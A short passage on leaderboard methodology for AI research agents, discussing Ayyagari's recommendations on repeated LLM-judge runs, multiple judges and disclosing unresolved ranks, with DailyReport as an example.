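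Ayyagari recommends that leaderboards run each judge at least five times, use more than one judge, and disclose which neighbouring ranks the data can separate. The five runs are the least useful of these steps for a benchmark with few tasks, because most of the uncertainty in the table comes from the prompts. Disclosing unresolved ranks takes almost no effort. On DailyReport, for example, the o3, Gemini and o4-mini research agents could share a rank.
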